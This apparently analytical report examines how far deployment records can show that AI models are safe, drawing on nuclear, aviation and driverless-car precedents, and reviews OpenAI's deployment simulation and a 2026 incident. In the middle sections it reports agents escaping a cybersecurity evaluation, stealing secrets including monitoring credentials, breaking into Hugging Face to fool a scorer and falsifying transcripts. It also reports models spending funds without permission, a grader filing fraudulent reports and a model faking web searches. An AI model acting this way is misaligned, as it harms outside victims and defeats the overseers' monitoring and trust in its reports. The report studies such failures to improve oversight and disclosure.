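After n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. A hospital that has given a new drug to 300 patients without a severe reaction can therefore rule out reaction rates above about 1 in 100. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 patients are too few to show that.

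If the five American pilot reactors all ran for a year without a serious accident, the exact equation would put the upper limit on their accident rate at 45% a year.

The NRC's benchmark for reactors is one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that reactors meet it, operators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 68 years of running all 440 or so of the world's reactors. The actual record is about 20,000 reactor-years with three core-melt accidents. With no accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3 divided by the number of reactor-years. That 3 rises to about 4.7 after one accident, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The world's record therefore shows only that accidents happen less than once in about 2,600 reactor-years. Operators would need to run the same number of reactors for roughly 130 more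 years without an accident to bring that limit down to the benchmark.

A new design starts with no record at all, so regulators have to rely on probabilistic risk assessment.

### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over a 30-year lifetime, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

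By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion clean hours to demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of a further t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to trust the program. To believe the program will run for a million hours without failing after testing it for a thousand, the observer would essentially have to believe it before the test began.

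Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give them only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

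Engineers can also repair each fault as it appears and watch the program improve. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. But if the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

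Progress slows because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers had to increase its total running time almost 12-fold to cut its failure rate to just over a quarter of what it had been. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so failure-free hours from before the repair are weaker evidence that the program is reliable. Engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain their confidence in it.

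These results are consistent with some software being very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large failure in 1990. They argue that nobody can know a program is this reliable before it has had a great deal of use. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

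### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organization. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

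Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20% of its true value. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet of 100 cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but the estimate would still require 96 deaths.

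Injuries are far more common than deaths, so developers can measure the injury rate with less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is no higher. Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of the robotaxi company Waymo, had covered only 1.3 million miles by 2015, with trained operators ready to take over.

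Waymo has since driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel to produce useful statistics. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million fully autonomous miles driven by the end of March. Its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The mileage Waymo lists for its five areas had reached about 271 million by the end of June. The company estimates that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes over that distance, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Three crashes are consistent with a true average as high as 7.8 for that distance, but even then Waymo's rate would be less than a seventh of the human one, provided the human benchmark is right.

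Estimates based on larger numbers of crashes are even more reliable. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 357 fewer, which implies about 78 crashes instead of 435. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo had enough data to compare 11 types of crash separately. It found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists.

Staged deployment worked for Waymo partly because crashes are frequent and easy to count. They leave damage, and Waymo reports its crash data to federal safety authorities. Crashes are also mostly independent, since a collision in Phoenix does not make one in Atlanta more likely. Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with decades of records on human drivers. A single crash also hurts few people, so a city can tolerate errors while the evidence accumulates.

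The evidence covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven, which analysts caution are limited to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also hard to assess because, at the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three over 271 million miles. Even a record with none would barely show that Waymo does no worse. The cars also used several versions of the software over those miles, and a faulty update could reach every car at once.

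### Counting failures in AI models

AI developers can collect trials much faster than car makers. On a public service with 10 million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will happen about 100 times on the first day. If a fault that the developer would have noticed does not occur that day, the rule of three puts its rate below 3 in 10 million. Wide release is therefore a very efficient way to learn about common faults.

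Heavier use during a trial period does not lower the limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe. More conversations lower the limit on the risk of each one, but also provide more chances for a catastrophe. By the rule of three, after a year without a catastrophe, the upper limit is three catastrophes in the next year of equal use, whether the service handled a thousand conversations or a trillion. To show that the risk was below 1% a year, the developer would need 300 such years. A developer that wants this assurance sooner needs evidence other than the record of use.

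The trial period starts again with each new model. If a developer replaces its model after three months without a catastrophe, the limit for that model is 12 catastrophes a year. Earlier models' records are evidence about the new model only to the extent that it resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a developer whose last n products all succeeded. If the products are similar and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models without a disaster, the eleventh would still have about an 8% chance of causing one. Littlewood and Strigini thought their assumptions were probably optimistic, because new products often differ from old ones in ways that matter.

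OpenAI's own measurements show how much successive models can differ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used automated graders to check how often four models in the GPT-5 series misbehaved in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 answers. Extremist content rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0, though such low rates rest on very few cases. The rate of answers that encouraged self-harm or gave unsafe advice about it hardly changed. GPT-5's record was therefore a good guide to only some of its successor's faults, and no one could have told which ones from that record alone.

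A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer might have missed some misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real answers and found no new type of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of any one new type would be about 1 in 233,000. But they assumed that their audit could overlook a type that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for several new types at once, so they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000. On the service with 10 million conversations a day, a misbehaviour with a rate just below that limit could happen almost 300 times a day.

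The rule of three assumes that future inputs resemble past ones, but attackers can choose inputs that don't. Suppose one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would take about 100 days to send it by chance. An attacker can search for it deliberately, then send it a thousand times in an afternoon or publish it for others to use. The earlier clean record would be almost no help in estimating the risk from attackers, even though it was accurate about ordinary users.

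Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so their failures should be even less independent. If failures come in groups of 1,000, perhaps because many agents read the same misleading web page, then 10 million conversations amount to only 10,000 independent trials. The limit rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000, and each failure affects 1,000 conversations.

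### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has developed a method, Deployment Simulation, to learn about a new model's common faults before release. Its researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off just before one of the model's answers. The unreleased model then writes its own answer. Automated graders count known types of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations to see how accurate the simulation's forecast was.

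The method is meant to avoid two weaknesses of ordinary safety tests. Testers usually choose difficult or suspicious prompts, which do not show how often a problem will arise in normal use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 5.1%, for the simulated conversations.

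A mismatch between tests and use can make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A developer therefore cannot correct for the mismatch by adding a fixed safety margin to every test score.

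Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tested the simulation on three launches, two of them in retrospect, and compared it with OpenAI's existing set of prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the older prompts. Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

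The hardest comparison was with a forecast that the next model will misbehave as often as the last, which needs no new test. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, when a developer most needs a warning. The researchers improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the results. The forecasts they had registered before release beat neither the older prompts nor the previous rates by a statistically significant margin.

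The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live system. They estimated that a perfect replay would have cut the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. But when they audited a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, they found that the method would have revealed the behaviour before release.

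Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send messages, which would be risky on live systems. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model, asked to pick out the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

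### What developers still learn only from release

Deployment Simulation weakens one argument for releasing a model to learn about it. If a fault appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a developer with good records can now often find it by replaying past conversations, without exposing anyone to the fault. A developer that first discovers such a fault through its customers should have to explain why the replay missed it.

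But those records come from earlier releases, so the method relies on iterative deployment and does not replace it. It works best when people use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, users will make requests that do not appear in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in what a model can do. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it may not capture how a user and a model influence each other over a long exchange.

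OpenAI does not expect the simulation method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but the service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one a day. Release would expose the failure quickly, but relying on release to find it is acceptable only if the first few cases do little harm.

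Nubank, a digital bank, also uses simulation to supplement live testing in customer service. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), Nubank's engineers run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and have caught faulty tool use before it reached customers. They still test the versions that pass on live customers, because the simulation does not perfectly reproduce real use. OpenAI likewise calls its method a complement to adversarial testing. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

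Outsiders can check some of this work. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An independent auditor could therefore notice a large change in a common fault, but would struggle to confirm a developer's precise figures.

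Neither replay nor release provides a sample of catastrophes that have never happened. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that its safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they needed separate protection as well. Engineers can test for that failure rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million, but demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million failure-free trials. A second AI model that checks the first may not be an independent barrier if both were trained on similar data, because an input that causes one to fail could also cause the other to fail.

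## How warning signs are caught or missed

Most hazardous industries have few catastrophes to learn from but many smaller failures. Since the 1970s, nuclear operators and airlines have built systems to collect reports of these precursors, work out how close each one came to causing an accident, and warn everyone who could suffer the same failure.

### Scoring a near miss

In 1978, a group reviewing the Reactor Safety Study for the NRC recommended applying the study's methods to precursors as they occurred. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor program the following year. Its first analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from American plants, covering 1969 to 1979, and identified 169 precursors.

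Plant operators must tell the NRC about serious events within hours and send a written report on these and many lesser events within 60 days. Analysts then mark whatever broke as failed in a risk model of the plant and recalculate the chance of core damage, which is called the conditional core damage probability.

In the invented event tree, a plant loses power from the grid. If everything else is in working order, the core is damaged only if both generators fail (0.01), the steam-driven pump fails (0.05) and staff do not restore power in time (0.2). The conditional probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000. If one generator is already out for repair, the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the probability of core damage rises to 1 in 1,000, the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor. In both cases the power comes back and nobody is hurt, but core damage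 was ten times as likely with one generator out.

Analysts can also score a fault even if no emergency exposed it. Suppose one generator is out of service for a tenth of a year and the grid never fails. During that time, the chance of having no working generator in an emergency is 0.1 instead of 0.01, an increase of 0.09. The added risk of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 4.5 in a million, which is enough to count as a precursor.

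This method stops people from ranking events by the damage they happened to do. But analysts can score only what the model includes, so if the model leaves out floods, they can't score a sea wall that is too low.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. One instrument indicated that the cooling system was full, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and the core was undamaged.

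The follow-up focused on why the valve had stuck. Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, were more worried about the operators' decision to stop the pumps. They wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers, but the proposal stalled and no warning went out.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island, while it was running near full power. The operators misread the same kind of instrument and cut back the same kind of pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident listed the failure to pass on earlier lessons among its causes.

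American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, partly because they feared that another accident anywhere would threaten all of them. INPO's staff screen event reports from every plant, look for causes that other plants might share, and send out recommendations. Each plant compares these with its own equipment and procedures and makes the necessary changes. About every two years, an INPO team visits to check that the changes are in place. INPO's ratings reach the utilities' chief executives and can affect a plant's insurance costs, so managers have reason to act on a warning about another plant's reactor. INPO keeps its plant assessments confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from judging how strict they are.

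### Reports that pilots can safely file

Airlines had a similar failure. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA pilots.

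The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who wrote it, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or whoever else can fix it. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for most people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

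People have filed about two million of these reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is. The reports are more useful for identifying problems and understanding how they arose.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

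| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Kept running training and evaluations |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents moving through the internal network | Investigated, but decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and removed the agents' access |
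| 7 July | Nobody leading the response yet understood the significance of the agents' messages | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face and published a notice |

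OpenAI's team in May and its responders in June knew about the message board before the attack, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a damaged service and repaired it, much as the follow-up at Davis-Besse had focused on the valve. The repair also wiped the message board, but the agents built another the day after testing resumed.

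In the formula for learning from a fault, the longest delay was t₂, the time news takes to reach someone who can act. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, so noticing the problem took about two weeks. Recognizing it as a reason to stop took nearly eight more weeks. Once OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, it published a notice within a day.

Nobody has a risk model of an AI laboratory like the ones the NRC uses for reactors, so an analyst could not have calculated a conditional probability for the June alert. But the responders could have asked how many barriers remained between the agents and an outside victim. The agents were already moving through the internal network, and others had reached the internet a month earlier. That left few barriers apart from the agents' restraint and other companies' security.

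The detection on 19 July was also partly luck. The alert came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned about its role from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool is a weak layer of defence if the agents being monitored can obtain its credentials.

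Some warning signs were in OpenAI's data. OpenAI later found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A routine review of either pattern might have prompted questions before anything escaped.

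### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI's public products have several protections that these agents lacked, including instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left out the classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a reasonable way to test ability, but it calls for stronger protection elsewhere. The engineers who destroyed the BORAX-I reactor also removed a safeguard, but they protected themselves by staying half a mile away.

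OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what the agents did. An alert alone would not have been enough either, since staff found real misbehaviour after the alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

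OpenAI's new rule on pausing addresses that problem more directly. After the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to continue a test rather than a reason to stop it, which is a small version of the prove-first norm.

If the rule had covered the June alert, the responders would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI ranks as most severe, and someone might have ranked an alert about internal network traffic lower. The rule's value therefore depends on how OpenAI ranks alerts, and on whether staff who stop an expensive run by mistake are spared blame, as sailors on a carrier deck are.

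Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In July, the people who approved the restart did not know what others in the company had already seen.

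### Before the model reached the market

An internal research prototype that OpenAI never released or intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and OpenAI had released that model by late August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The failure therefore came before what most people would call deployment, and most of it fell outside the clearest European reporting rules.

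Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models and the infrastructure around them, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that both duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. A comparable nuclear rule would exempt accidents during the testing of a new reactor.

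OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents, starting when a company becomes aware of them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the authorities, who don't have to tell the public.

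These deadlines would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI published its notice soon after making the connection. A duty to report precursors might have mattered more. The events of May and June had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, but they resembled events that a nuclear operator must report even when they have no consequences.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, set out an internal procedure for detecting possible safety incidents, judging their severity, notifying the right teams and deciding whether the law required a report. The first messages between agents appeared that same month, but a written procedure helps only if the person who sees an odd event recognizes it as an incident.

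### Disclosure since the breach

On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German software wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company had classed the posts as misalignment rather than a security incident. The Next Web notes that the episode does not fit neatly into the European categories either, since it involved no obvious breach or serious harm.

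On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing AI safety incidents. Any employee can now flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and an employee whose concern is overruled can take it to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer.

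OpenAI admitted that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Its new targets are an improvement, but they are voluntary. OpenAI also still decides what to publish, even though its reputation is at stake, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval.

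By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). All four cases added that week happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

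The late discoveries are partly a good sign, because OpenAI was searching old records for problems it had missed. For the same reason, the total is weak evidence of whether its models are becoming more or less dangerous. To measure that, OpenAI would have to publish how many runs it searched and how likely its search was to find each kind of misbehaviour. Publication deadlines also don't help OpenAI find problems sooner.

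Australia experienced both delays. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

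According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old activity, about eight weeks after it happened. It told the Australian government almost four weeks later, in an email to a public inbox on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day, but the agency responsible for the portal did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

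OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Nuclear regulators avoid this conflict between speed and completeness by requiring a short notice within hours and a full report later. OpenAI's September framework allows an early notice but does not require one. The framework's slowest track covers cases like Australia's, in which someone outside the company may need to check for damage or close a security hole.

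In the latest of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. In one of the June cases, Forlini reported, a grader did not consistently flag that another model had bypassed a government website's access controls. Such cases should rank high as precursors, because a company with unreliable graders may not notice the next failure and may even reward it during training.

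Warnings have also started to pass between AI companies, though not through a body like INPO. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. If any of those events happened before July, an early warning might have prompted OpenAI to check its sandboxes. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has begun to collect such cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and two that companies shared anonymously. Those two are a modest start, but they show that AI companies will sometimes tell an intermediary about incidents they will not publish under their own names.

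### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

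OpenAI described agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR improved on this explanation by finding that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. So hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Air-accident investigators, by contrast, can usually rely on a flight recorder that the pilots cannot rewrite.

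OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody at the company stopped them in May, June or early July.

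OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. But the researchers also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator who needs an invitation will always face some pressure of this kind.

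The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an accident without being invited. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, and it can demand records, question witnesses and take possession of wreckage. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts to help establish the facts, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board decides the probable cause. It can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as well as the airline. The FAA must reply to its recommendations within 90 days but does not have to accept them.

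A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for AI companies to grant the same level of access and editorial independence, or for legislators to require it after sufficiently severe incidents. METR has also called for independent root-cause investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants access that includes being able to search training data for similar incidents. To be more thorough, investigators could remove parts of the data and see whether a model trained on the rest still misbehaved.

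AI companies currently take a legal risk when they are candid about incidents. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can look for causes while courts assign blame using other evidence. A similar protection for AI incidents would make companies more willing to report early warning signs. It would need limits like those in aviation, where pilots keep their licences when they report a mistake but can still lose them for causing a crash.

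## Whether society adapts between releases

OpenAI claims that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Adapting means learning what a new model can do, building defences, making rules and being able to apply them, since a warning helps only people who can act on it. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in software that hospitals use. The hospitals need to know this, their suppliers have to write repairs, and somebody has to install them. Legislators might set a deadline for repairing serious flaws, but it would achieve little unless officials could check that suppliers met it.

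### Fast releases and slow institutions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and its third successor, Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors before the end of the year. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From one Claude Opus model to the next, May 2025 to February 2026 | 86 days on average |
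| From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 | 97 days, then 29 |
| Repairing a serious software flaw found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| California's law on frontier AI, from first bill to taking effect | About 12 months |
| A school experiment with GPT-4, from the trial to publication | About 20 months |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |

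A software maker can often fix a flaw before the next model comes out, but a legislature can seldom pass a law in that time. Legislatures don't need a new law for every release, because some new models differ little from the last and a well-written law also covers later ones. But the EU's draft AI Act was 19 months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models.

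### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the clearest test so far of whether a staged release gives society time to adapt.

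According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic wrote in the same update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the new safeguards stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure. Defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use, with safeguards for*.

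The restricted period lasted 63 days. Under its policy, Anthropic gave maintainers of open-source programs 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, so a maintainer who received a report on the first day of Glasswing had 27 days left when Fable 5 came out. About 150 more organizations joined the project only a week before the general release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026).

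These dates understate the defenders' head start. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, attackers could not use the model's full hacking ability, so the head start continued after June. It would last until someone bypassed the safeguards or another company released a similar model without them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Outsiders can measure only part of the project, mainly the flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software. A message on Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures are on the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

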